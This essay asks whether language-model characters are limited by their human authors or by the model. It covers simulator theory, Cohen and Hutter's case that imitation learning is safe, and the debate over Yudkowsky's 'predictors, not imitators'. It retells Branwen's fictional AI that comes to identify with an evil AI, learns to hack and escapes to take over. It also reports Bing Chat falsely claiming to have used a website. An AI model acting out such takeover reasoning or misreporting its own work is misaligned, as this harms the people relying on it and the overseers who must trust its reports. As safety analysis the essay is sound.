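# When a language model plays a genius or a villain: does the human author or the model set the character's limits?

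## Author, model and character: what the question is

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. By making these predictions one after another, it can write whole stories and role-plays with invented characters. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and users often ask for characters with a particular level of skill, such as a brilliant physicist, a beginner at chess or a criminal mastermind.

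In human fiction, the author's ability limits how much skill a character can actually show. A novelist may call a character the greatest mathematician alive, but cannot print a proof that the novelist has no way of finding. A language model learned to write from human authors, so its characters may inherit those authors' limits. Or the model may count as the author, in which case its characters can do whatever the model can do, which may be less or more than a human writer could manage. Which of these is true bears on the wider claim that a system trained to imitate humans will not exceed human ability. A fictional genius who solved, on the page, a problem that no human writer could solve would be evidence against that claim.

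### How a language model produces a character

The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), the probability of a token given the n tokens before it. To produce text, a much simpler program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back to the model. Drawing a token this way is called sampling, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to a different story each time, so a single output is weak evidence of what a model usually does.

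The probabilities come from training, which begins with pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of mostly human text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Predicting well requires some arithmetic and some psychology, though nobody sets out to teach the model either. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example of each. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something that does the job of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants.

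A base model, which has only been through pretraining, just continues documents. Shanahan and his co-authors describe turning it into a chatbot in two steps. Developers first write a script-like preamble that describes a helpful assistant and usually includes some sample dialogue. Software then inserts the user's messages into the script and returns the model's continuation as the assistant's reply. If the preamble describes someone polite and well informed, the most likely next line is one such a person would say.

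Commercial developers then post-train the model, adjusting it so that its replies score better by some standard, such as a human rater's opinion of how helpful a reply is or a program's check on whether an answer is correct. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines a character, whom they call the Assistant, and that a person using a chatbot is still dealing with something like a figure in a story. In *The persona selection model*, a plain-language companion to the post, Anthropic is confident that this account captures an important part of how current chatbots behave. It is less sure that the account is complete, or that it will still hold after longer and more intensive post-training.

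### Role-play, simulators and simulacra

Ben Schmidt gave an early statement of this view in *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), a blog post written the week Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, was in the news for declaring its love to a journalist. Schmidt wrote that the model "is the author of a character", and that mistaking the character for a real person makes as little sense as mistaking Hamlet for one. He compared the model to a chess engine. If someone turns the board round mid-game, two human players will be thrown because each has plans for one side, but a pair of engines will carry on as before. A language model likewise predicts both sides of a conversation, and the software lets it write only one.

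Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose role-play as the general description of what chatbots do, but note that a model, unlike an actor in a scripted play, has not settled on a part beforehand. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the player then has the software generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. This could not happen if the program had fixed on one object at the start. They suggest that the model similarly keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

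Their vocabulary comes from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022), which calls the model a simulator and the figures that appear in its text simulacra (singular: simulacrum). Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern how a person sitting an exam behaves. If the person fails, that is not evidence of a limit in those laws. Likewise, a wrong answer from one simulacrum does not show that the simulator could not have produced a right one through another.

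The vocabulary is easy to misread, as Charlie Steiner explained in the discussion beneath the essay. Sampling from a model is a simulation in the sense that the text so far is the state of a small world and the model supplies the rule for how that state changes. This does not mean that the model works by internally recreating the people and events behind its training text. A model can write a convincing codebreaker without containing anything like a codebreaker's mind. Oliver Habryka went further and called the essay's core thesis wrong, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that GPT models are predictors, not imitators.

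Both works that introduced these terms treat the model's ability as an upper limit on its characters. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its simulacra. Janus holds that a predictive model can simulate agents of any degree of competence, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". Neither claim rests on an experiment. If the model's level means the best result it achieves on a task under any prompt, then no character can beat it, because the character's result is one of the model's results. Under that definition, the claims need no experiment. They leave open whether a given character gets anywhere near the model's level, and whether that level can exceed that of the humans who wrote the training text.

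### What the story says and what the page shows

Suppose a detective in a story finds a note that reads PHHW DW GDZQ, and the narrator reports that he glanced at it and had the answer within a minute. This is the detective's claimed ability, which the writer can give him without any skill at codebreaking. His exhibited ability is what a reader can verify from his words, which here means the correct plaintext. Each letter in the note stands three places further along the alphabet than the letter it replaces, so the message is MEET AT DAWN. If the detective announces "the gold is in the cellar", he hasn't solved the cipher, even if the narrator calls him a genius.

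Human writers can get around this by having the detective solve the cipher between chapters, or by writing the message first and encrypting it afterwards, so they never have to solve it themselves. The example therefore tests an author's ability only if someone else supplies the cipher and its solution hasn't been published, which rules out the three-place shift found in children's books of codes. Writers can also take longer than their characters, so a detective may solve in a minute what took the novelist a month and several conversations with a cryptographer. A fair measure of a human author's ability therefore includes research and revision, but it doesn't show that the author could work at the detective's speed.

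A model writing the same scene faces a difficulty that the novelist does not, because it samples the words in order and never goes back to revise them. If the detective sees the answer in a flash, the model must produce the plaintext without writing out any working. If he mutters his way through the alphabet, the model can draw on each line of muttering when it predicts the next, and may well do better at finding the plaintext.

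Schmidt's post contains a real case of a model claiming an ability it did not show. Thomas Rice, whose screenshots Schmidt reproduces, gave Bing Chat a message in a standard encoding that represents data as plain characters. Bing Chat returned several translations of the same string. In one the message offered a riddle, in another it asked the reader to guess the sender, and in a third it came from "Human B to Sydney". In some replies Bing Chat also claimed to have used a website for the decoding. At most one translation could have been right. Shanahan and his co-authors offer a general test, which is to generate the reply many times and see whether its meaning varies. If it varies widely, the model is making things up. Stable answers suggest that the model has learned the claim as fact, though the claim may be false. The cipher is a convenient example because anyone can check an answer directly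 by encrypting the proposed plaintext again and comparing the result with the original.

A wrong plaintext can still have more than one explanation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the correct temperature, or may have chosen the number for an unrelated purpose, such as a coded message to readers. Similarly, when the model's detective gets the cipher wrong, the model may have predicted that the detective would fail, or it may be unable to break the cipher. Closer study of that one story will not settle which, so the same model has to attempt the same cipher while writing other characters.

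### What might set the limit

The character's limits may come from the writer whom the text resembles. A base model continues a passage roughly as its likeliest author would, and most crime novelists cannot break a serious cipher. Rohin Shah, in the discussion of *Simulators*, defends a similar first approximation for base models, which is to work out which real process most probably produced the text so far and then predict what that process would write next. He grants that this is false if taken literally, since no model will factor enormous numbers just because the text calls for it. One test would be to put the same cipher into a pastiche of a pulp thriller and into the minutes of a codebreakers' workshop, and to describe the solver as a genius in both. If the model breaks the cipher in the minutes but fails in the thriller, the imitated writer is setting the limit.

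The limit might instead be the skill of the best codebreaker anywhere in the training text. In that case a suitable prompt would let the detective surpass the thriller writer, and larger models would bring him closer to the strongest human experts, but his results would then level off. "Best" is unclear when a task needs two skills. Breaking a cipher whose plaintext is in Basque takes both cryptanalysis and Basque, and the training text may include experts in each but nobody with both. A model that broke it would have outdone every individual writer using only what the writers had collectively recorded. Shah thinks base models rarely combine knowledge in this way by default. His example is a rap about the benefits of blood donation that is also careful with the evidence, and he says the way to get one is often to write a prompt suggesting the unusual sort of author who could produce it.

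If the model itself sets the limit, the detective should fail wherever the model fails, however expert the writer it is imitating. Chatbots have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". These mistakes do not suit a knowledgeable assistant, and Marks and colleagues attribute them to the underlying model's limitations. More striking evidence would be a detective who solves ciphers that nobody represented in the training text could have solved.

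If a heavily post-trained model played a detective with superhuman skill, that would show that the character is not limited to a human author's level, but not whether imitating humans was enough to get him there. The model may have learned methods that no human demonstrated by practising on problems with checkable answers. Marks and colleagues report that it is poorly understood how much post-training adds and how much it merely draws out what the model learned in pretraining. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to acquire skill at hard chess puzzles from scratch.

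### The anecdote of the smarter answer

Schmidt quotes a thief in the 2001 film *Heist* who is asked how he worked out a plan if he is not that smart. The thief replies, "I tried to imagine a fella smarter than myself", and says he then asked himself what that man would do. Schmidt doubts the trick works for people but says language models do this all the time.

Scott Alexander (2023) tells a well-known story on his blog *Astral Codex Ten* about a user who asked a GPT model a question and got a dumb answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a smart answer. Alexander argues that the model was at first completing a text about the question rather than trying to answer it, and that the second prompt gave it a different text to complete, in which a very clever machine replies.

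That explanation is plausible, but it fits three different accounts of what happened. The new wording may have led the model to imitate a better-informed writer, or to draw on the best that any writer had written on the subject. Or the model may have been able to answer correctly all along, and the first prompt gave it no reason to. On all three accounts, the second answer should be better than the first. Their predictions differ only when a question is too hard for the writer being imitated, or for all the writers. A question whose answer an ordinary user could recognise as smart was probably not that hard.

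The difference could also be due to chance. Because outputs are sampled, the first prompt might have produced the smart answer on a second try, and two outputs cannot rule that out. The comparison would need many questions with checkable answers and many samples under each prompt. Retellings have also added somewhat to the story. The user quoted in *Simulators* reports telling the AI to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and immediately getting the correct answer, and remarks that this works "for some reason". In the quotation, the user does not mention an earlier, worse answer.

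## The argument that a character stays at its human author's level

No human knows how to take over the world, so a story in which a machine does it is a clear test of the view that a character can show no more skill than a human author could give it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind use this case to argue that a model telling such a story would not bring the takeover about. They write about imitation learners, which learn only to predict what a human would do next. A base model is an imitation learner that predicts a writer's next words.

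Cohen and Hutter's general case for safety is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone, and training pushes it to be indistinguishable from a person. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a rigorous argument for it, and they reply to six attempts. Their replies appear in a preprint, which Vasco Grilo (2024) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. The abstract of the *AI Magazine* version, from November 2025, lists the same six arguments and still attributes the one about fictional characters to the writer Gwern Branwen.

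In the forum's discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew agreed that imitation learning is probably safe but found the short argument weak. He wrote that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has had the ability, so history is no evidence of what a person would do with it. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in gaining more wealth long before they could threaten anyone. Matthew still maintained that imitators are safe because they will not be very powerful. On his view, safety depends on how much an imitator can do, which Cohen and Hutter address when they discuss fictional characters.

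### The Character Destiny Argument and the reply

Branwen's 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, follows HQU, an AI system in training at a fictional company, which comes across an old web dialogue with an evil AI named Clippy that wants to make paperclips. HQU plays Clippy's part to predict the dialogue, and finds that Clippy's circumstances match its own. It assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy. It then estimates that Clippy would collect a reward so large by seizing the computers that set its score that even this tiny chance outweighs everything else. HQU starts to favour actions Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and treats each one as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability therefore climbs to 0.1% and keeps rising, until HQU breaks out through a badly written website.

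Cohen and Hutter find an argument implicit in this story and restate it in three steps:

1. An imitator of human text comes to believe that its own recent words belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues those words in the way it expects the story to continue.
3. The story leads to a takeover and human extinction, so the imitator causes both.

They call this the Character Destiny Argument, and note that Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss, not likely.

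Their reply begins with the first step. Humans on Earth wrote the training text, so a good predictor has no reason to prefer another explanation unless the opening words plainly start a story about a superintelligence. They accept that someone could write such an opening on purpose and mention ChaosGPT, an agent built on a GPT model whose user told it to destroy humanity.

Suppose a model is predicting the words of a human who is writing about a superintelligence on the verge of taking over the world. The writer doesn't know how to do that, and can at best describe a high-level strategy and report that it worked. Such a story can put the character in charge of its fictional world, but the words that would put anyone in charge of the real world are very different, and no human can supply them. Cohen and Hutter ask the reader to imagine writing this kind of story in a Google document, with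 the character's actions connected to an internet terminal. The character would not take over the world, and a model imitating the writer would do no better.

Branwen's own text fits this description well, since it claims two abilities for Clippy in a sentence each without demonstrating them. Clippy gets its first money from a flaw in how a new cryptocurrency calculates its proofs, but the narrator doesn't show the calculation. Later a more advanced Clippy pities its predecessor for being unable to explain why the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in number theory, is obviously true, but the story doesn't include the explanation.

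The reply does not answer every part of the story. HQU came from an evolutionary search for high reward, and it has trained on games, web tasks and programming problems. It already programs at the level of the top one percent when it attacks the website, and it later spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power to search for better plans. Playing Clippy gives HQU an aim, but its skill comes from the reward training and the search. Cohen and Hutter's three steps keep the role-play and leave out the reward, so they refute a version of the scenario in which the system is a pure imitator. Cohen and Hutter would probably see no conflict here, because they conclude that the danger lies in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to raise a reward, and in other long-term planners, which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They ask regulators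 to restrict those systems and to treat imitators differently.

### What the reply takes for granted

The reply works only if the model closely imitates a person who writes this kind of story, the software samples words at the probabilities the model assigns to them, and later training has not added skill.

Some theory supports the premise of close imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives finite error bounds for an imitator that acts in a general environment and cannot start again after a mistake. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) states an informal expectation that an imitator will mostly act as its human mentor would. It contrasts the imitator with another kind of cautious agent, which may outperform some mentors and therefore their imitators too. Both papers concern idealised learners, and a language model may imitate less well.

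If the imitation is poor, the likeliest result is a worse story, in which the villain contradicts himself or loses track of his scheme and the text still contains no working plan. The conclusion is threatened only if the errors make the character more capable. Cohen and Hutter describe how this could happen in another argument in the paper, which they take from David Krueger. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner might adopt the simpler idea. They answer that the learner has to account for all its data, and that a model of human behaviour which switches to perfect planning in a few special contexts would be oddly complicated. Besides, no human has ever planned perfectly in the extreme sense that ends in taking over the world. This is a good answer to the worry about a sudden leap in ability, but it does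 less to rule out small gains, such as those of a model that fails to reproduce some of a writer's careless slips.

The premise about the kind of writer matters because the opening text may determine whom the model imitates, as with the cipher set in a thriller or in a codebreakers' minutes. If a takeover story opens like an engineer's incident report, the model may imitate an engineer, which raises the character's limit to the engineer's. The conclusion about takeover still holds, since no engineer has a working plan either. Uncertainty over which human is writing does not give the villain such a plan, because a plain mixture of experts cannot beat the best one among them. The conclusion would fail if the training text included writing by systems more capable than people, because the model would then have a better source than any human for a superintelligence's words.

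If a model draws words at their natural frequency, its stories succeed and fail about as often as those of the writers it imitates. Users can easily change this by lowering the sampling temperature or by generating many versions and keeping the best. Suppose that writers of a certain kind would find the correct solution to a puzzle once in a thousand attempts, and that the model imitates them perfectly. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent continuations is correct is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000, it is over 99%. The user needs some way to recognise the correct one, which may be easy for a puzzle. For a plan to take over the world, the human success rate is presumably so close to zero that no practical number of attempts would help, and nobody can test the candidates without carrying them out.

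If later training has added skill, the human author no longer sets the limit and the reply doesn't apply. This is already the usual situation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive base.

### How writers create characters cleverer than themselves

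Cohen and Hutter's comparison with a person typing a story doesn't settle how capable that person can make the character look. Science-fiction writers have faced this question in practice. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, never wrote what he called the "important" story, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces the passage in which Vinge recalls this. Vinge decided that writers should keep their superhumans offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or in senile old age. Each option lets the author avoid showing the superhuman mind at work.

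Vinge later found a more elaborate way round the problem, which he explains in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*. He set *A Fire Upon the Deep* in a galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain regions, so that he could write about people in those regions. He admits this assumption is magical. He also praises Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* for following events from roughly the 2010s into the 2070s, and says Stross no longer seriously claimed realism for the last part.

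Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes both fiction and AI theory, turned Vinge's experience into the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how a much smarter character would think, the author would have to be that smart. Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI, illustrates the rule with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play equally well by making those moves, but predicting that Deep Blue will win takes no such skill. Similarly, a novelist can safely write that a superintelligent villain won without being able to write the villain's moves.

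Yudkowsky wrote a guide to intelligent characters as a series of Tumblr posts, which katydee (2014), in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, recommended to readers of the forum LessWrong. According to Arbital's summary, the guide lists three ways to cheat the rule a little:

- The author can plant useful resources in earlier chapters. A prisoner who opens a lock with a magnet in chapter nine seems resourceful, but the author put the magnet in her pocket in chapter two.
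- The author can choose only puzzles that the character is able to solve, while the character seems to cope with whatever happens.
- The author can declare that a good-sounding idea works. In real life, many ideas that sound good fail.

Yudkowsky stresses that all of these devices take effort from the author. They also do little to raise a character's exhibited ability. For example, if a reader gave the author a new lock and took away the magnet, the prisoner would stay in her cell. Declaring success, the device a takeover story depends on most, adds nothing a reader could check.

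Other techniques do make a character appear more capable. The most obvious is for the author to spend more time on a problem than the character does. Arbital cites the novelist Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took its author months. Niven adds that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write. Extra time helps only with problems the author can eventually solve.

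Research can take a character beyond the author's own ability, because the author can use the work of more skilled people. Yasunari Kawabata's novel *The Master of Go* fictionalises a real match that he had reported on, so its moves are those of strong professional players, and he did not have to find them himself. An author who consults experts can, in principle, give a character the best answer that any of them has found. That is far above the level of most novelists, but it is still a human level, and it covers only questions that some human has answered.

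A model that imitates finished fiction imitates the results of all this labour. It must produce a line that took the author a week to write, without the author's time, notes or access to experts. Critics of the view that a character stays at its author's level begin their own argument from this difference.

### Feats smaller than taking over the world

Cohen and Hutter's reply is strong largely because the feat they chose is planning a successful takeover, which no author can do, no matter how long they work or whom they consult. Most other feats in fiction are things that some humans can do in reality.

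A thriller's villain might be a chemist who writes out a synthesis route, a series of reactions that turns available materials into some compound. Chemists design and publish such routes. Most thriller writers would skip steps or get them wrong, since few readers would notice, but a writer with a chemistry degree could include a route that works, and any writer could copy one from a journal. A faithful imitator of thriller writers would therefore usually produce a wrong route and occasionally a correct one. A user who wanted the correct route could still reword the opening until the model was imitating a chemist's paper. Generating many versions would help less, because the user would need a laboratory to find out which route works.

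Proofs are easier to check, and software can check those written in a suitable formal language. A character who proves a textbook theorem demonstrates only research, because any author can look up the proof. A theorem that is hard but within reach of a good mathematician is like the puzzle that one attempt in a thousand solves. A user can generate thousands of attempts and use the software to find the correct one.

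Solving an unsolved problem looks closer to takeover, since no author has the answer to copy. But mathematicians sometimes solve open problems, and a perfect imitator of mathematicians at work would solve some too. A fictional genius could therefore produce a proof that no human had yet found without showing more skill than a human has. To show that the character had surpassed every possible human author, we would need to know that no human could have found the proof in the same number of attempts, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that.

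Cohen and Hutter's paper doesn't rule out feats at this level. In answering another of the six arguments, they accept that predicting humans may require a model to simulate human planning, which they describe as a bit lazy and pretty high quality. They deny only that prediction would require perfect planning with unlimited resources. An imitator that plans as well as a capable person could be useful to someone with bad intentions long before it threatened humanity.

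The same applies to the individual steps of Branwen's takeover. Clippy breaks into the website by entering database commands through a web form, a standard attack, and later tricks employees of a game company with targeted emails. Human criminals do both, and a novelist with a background in computer security could describe either in enough detail to work. No human can supply the whole sequence, which also depends on Clippy running on about a billion hijacked devices at once. Cohen and Hutter's person with a Google document types one story at human speed. A model could write thousands in the same time, each at the level of its imagined author, and the comparison does not settle how much those stories could do together.

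## The argument that the model's own ability sets the limit

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability. GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, but Yudkowsky uses the name for language models in general. One of his several reasons is that a model writes without the time a novelist has for drafting. He also asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and trying to predict the next word of every text on the internet. He argues that the difficulty of this task is not limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, because people can easily write things that they could not have predicted.

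### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Someone could write a line by picking 89 and 97, multiplying them, and putting 8,633 in front. A model processes text from left to right, so it must factorise 8,633 to predict the rest of the line, although the writer only had to multiply. Yudkowsky accepts that no model will manage this with very large primes.

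Lists of hashes have the same property. A hash function turns a text into a short string that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can publish a list of hashes with the original texts, but predicting a text from its hash requires breaking the function. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make outputs that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A GAN could produce a convincing list the way a person does, by choosing each text first and then computing its hash. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that a GAN loses this advantage if it has to complete a text that someone else began, and that its task is then even harder than next-word prediction.

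Other texts record what happened in the world. To predict a sentence reporting the result of an experiment, a model would have to know how the experiment came out. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, gives an example that its writer credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors faced with a new disease note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. They don't understand the disease and are only writing down what happened. A model that learned to predict "fever" reliably, for this patient and the next, would have to have worked out something about how the disease develops.

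Drafting time widens the gap. A model has to predict on the fly a rap battle that took someone an hour to write, and it has a fixed number of processing steps for each word. Yudkowsky puts that number at 200, or however many layers GPT-4 has.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes between imitating people's mistakes and predicting them. To predict your mistakes, a mind must know you well enough to foresee which ones you will make. An actress with that knowledge could play you perfectly, making the same mistakes on stage, without being as error-prone as you are.

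Janus had made a broader claim in *Simulators* the year before, that something able to predict everything would be "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts", where a demonstrator is someone whose behaviour the model learns from. On this view, the limit on what a model can learn from a collection of texts is what they together reveal about the world, rather than the ability of the most capable writer. A thousand sets of case notes might contain enough to work out a disease that none of the doctors understood. Janus adds that getting such knowledge out of the data may not be easy.

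### The dispute over difficulty

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a harder task than being a human. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit replied that human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report next. Doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet, because either task would require understanding nearly everything. He mentioned a friend whose work on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson meant predicting the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. Scott Alexander draws a similar parallel between brains and language models in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026).

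Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit still thought the comparison made little sense without a standard of performance for each task, since a human could not predict internet text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 could not do what a human does. He also argued that failing at a task another system can do does not make one less intelligent overall. For example, he is not less intelligent than his phone because it can store a random number of 50,000 digits and he cannot.

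Kulveit also questioned the examples about errors. A person's random slips are about as predictable as lottery numbers, so a model with limited resources would waste them by trying to predict the slips. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that led to it. This weakens the actress analogy, because if she predicts your mistake in long division by following the same faulty procedure, her performance is no evidence that she could find the correct answer.

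Other critics asked how close any real model could come to perfect prediction. One commenter saw no reason to think that existing designs could predict so well with any realistic size and amount of text. Christiano illustrated the problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that trains on this game and wins a third of the time has done no better than chance, so the difficulty of perfect play is not evidence of the program's ability.

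Yudkowsky's reply to Kulveit narrows the claim. He wrote that he was answering people who think a model trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the text, and that his answer was "Nope." When LessWrong users later reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one still accused him of defending an easy claim, that the training task is prediction, under a title that makes a bolder claim about what the models are. Another defended the post, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this reviewer had read it as he intended. On this reading, doing the training task perfectly is harder than doing it as well as a human does, which is also true of chess and of calculating the digits of pi.

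The narrower claim is sound. Training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model passes human ability, and the list of primes alone is enough to ensure there is always room to improve. How far a real model gets depends on its size, design and data, and the argument includes no estimate of this.

### An able predictor of a mediocre writer

An extremely able predictor does not necessarily give its characters its own ability. Suppose a model is continuing a thriller in which the detective is about to announce the solution to a cipher. The author did not invent the cipher and had to try to break it like anyone else. Suppose authors in this position print the correct plaintext 5% of the time, and otherwise print one of a million plausible wrong phrases. A model that cannot break the cipher cannot pick out the right phrase, so it gives that phrase a probability of about one in a million, while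 a model that can break the cipher gives it 5%.

Pretraining scores a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, so lower scores are better. When the correct phrase appears, the model that cannot break the cipher scores about 20 bits and the codebreaking model about 4. In the other 95% of scenes, the codebreaking model scores slightly worse, because it gave some probability to an answer that the author missed. On average, it scores about 0.7 bits better per scene. Training therefore rewards codebreaking, as Yudkowsky says. But the codebreaking model gets its best score by giving the right answer a probability of 5%, so a detective whose answers are sampled from those probabilities will be right in one scene out of twenty. Making him right more often would worsen the model's score.

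In general, for a perfect predictor:

P(correct | opening) = Σₐ P(a | opening) × rₐ

Here a is a kind of author, and rₐ is how often that kind of author answers correctly after this opening. A more able model can estimate every term on the right-hand side more accurately, but this does not raise any rₐ. Similarly, the actress has to make your mistakes to play you faithfully, even if she knows better.

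Much of the model's effort goes into the other factor, working out who is writing. *Implications of predicting the next token* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, compares this to GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where in the world a random street view is from. The essay describes a user of AI Dungeon, a storytelling program that ran on GPT-3. At any point in any story, he could write that he was calling for the chopper, and a Vietnam-era helicopter would come to rescue him. The model had taken the phrase as a sign of a war story. This takes skill at reading clues, but it gives the character no skill beyond what the heroes of such stories usually have.

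The commenter titotal made a similar point about chess in reply to the post. An advanced model trained on all human games, but no games played by computers, would focus on modelling the psychology of a player like Magnus Carlsen. It would therefore play like a very strong human and lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win at chess. Cohen and Hutter's argument about takeover stories has the same form.

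Christiano asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the thinking it does to predict a human or the human reasoning it reproduces. He suggested comparing the model's forecasts when it is prompted directly for how a news story will turn out with its forecasts when it is prompted to continue a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. If continuing the reasoning gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans take. Christiano expected each prompt to do better in some ways, because a model picks up knowledge about news stories that people lack. A fictional character already has any skill the model gets by copying human reasoning, at roughly the level of the humans who reasoned that way, because the reasoning appears on the page as the character's own. Skill that the model uses to predict humans from the outside reaches the character only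 if the prediction requires it.

### When the extra skill would reach the character

One such case is when writers print answers they did not have to find. Unlike the cipher in the example above, most fictional ciphers are made by starting from the message, so the detective's solution is correct in nearly every book. To predict these books accurately, a model must give the correct plaintext most of the probability, which it can only do by breaking the cipher. If a user then supplies a new cipher in the same kind of scene, the model's detective may solve one that the imitated novelist could not have solved. This is a fictional version of Yudkowsky's list of primes. The effect occurs only with puzzles that someone can construct backwards from the answer, such as ciphers, riddles and murder mysteries, and not with problems like curing cancer.

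The text can also signal that the answer is right. In reply to titotal, Tom Shlomi observed that texts often state an outcome before describing how it came about. If a chess record names the winner first, a good enough predictor could be asked for a game that White wins, and it might then play White's side better than any human in the data. The same method could help the detective. Suppose authors get the plaintext right 5% of the time, and the sentence "the naval archive later confirmed his solution" appears fifty times as often before a correct solution as before a wrong one. After that sentence, the odds of a correct solution are 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%.

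A claim does not have this effect if the author can make it without being right. Novelists call their detectives geniuses about as often before a wrong solution as before a right one, so the word "genius" barely changes the odds that the solution is right. The confirming sentence would also lose its effect if novelists used it freely, as they probably do. It should work better in texts where somebody checked the answer, such as published competition solutions. titotal objected that a model that plays the winning side in this way would still be pattern matching on human games. If no writer ever solved a problem of this kind, there are no correct examples to favour, and the model would have to generalise from easier ones.

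Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a bolder method in March 2023. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could only match human performance, and Sutskever said he thought it could do better. If the neural network is smart enough, he said, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but the network has a good chance of working out how they would behave. Patel asked where it would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people. He argued that predicting people well means understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce their behaviour, so a good predictor should be able to guess what someone with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us" would do. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent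 degree".

The difficulty is that the training text contains nothing written by such a person and a great deal written by ordinary people imagining one. The most accurate continuation of "the wisest woman alive replied" is therefore what an ordinary writer would have her say. Sutskever's method works only if the prompt leads the model to predict the wise woman herself instead of the person inventing her. This might be possible if the model had learned how answers change as their writers become more skilled, from school homework to textbooks to research papers, and could extend that trend beyond the most skilled writers in the data. Sutskever described no experiment showing that a model can do this. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, they are likely to extrapolate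 badly to a person unlike anyone in the data.

Post-training changes the incentive. When developers reward a model for correct answers, giving the right plaintext a probability of only 5% lowers its expected reward. The model can then use the skill it built up in pretraining to play any character whose situation looks like a request for the answer. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought such training had made the question of a model trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024", although still useful as practice for harder questions.

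Finally, a character may show more skill than its author has because the model must do extra work to hold that skill back. To imitate a particular novelist perfectly, a model has to track what she does not know, and training may penalize mistakes about this only slightly. In the discussion of *Implications of predicting the next token*, a commenter wondered whether it would be easier for a model to reuse its own planning ability than to build a separate model of another planner who thinks much as it does. If the same is true of knowledge, the characters a model writes while imitating the novelist will sometimes know things that she does not. Later experiments measure how often this happens.

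### Five facts from five fields

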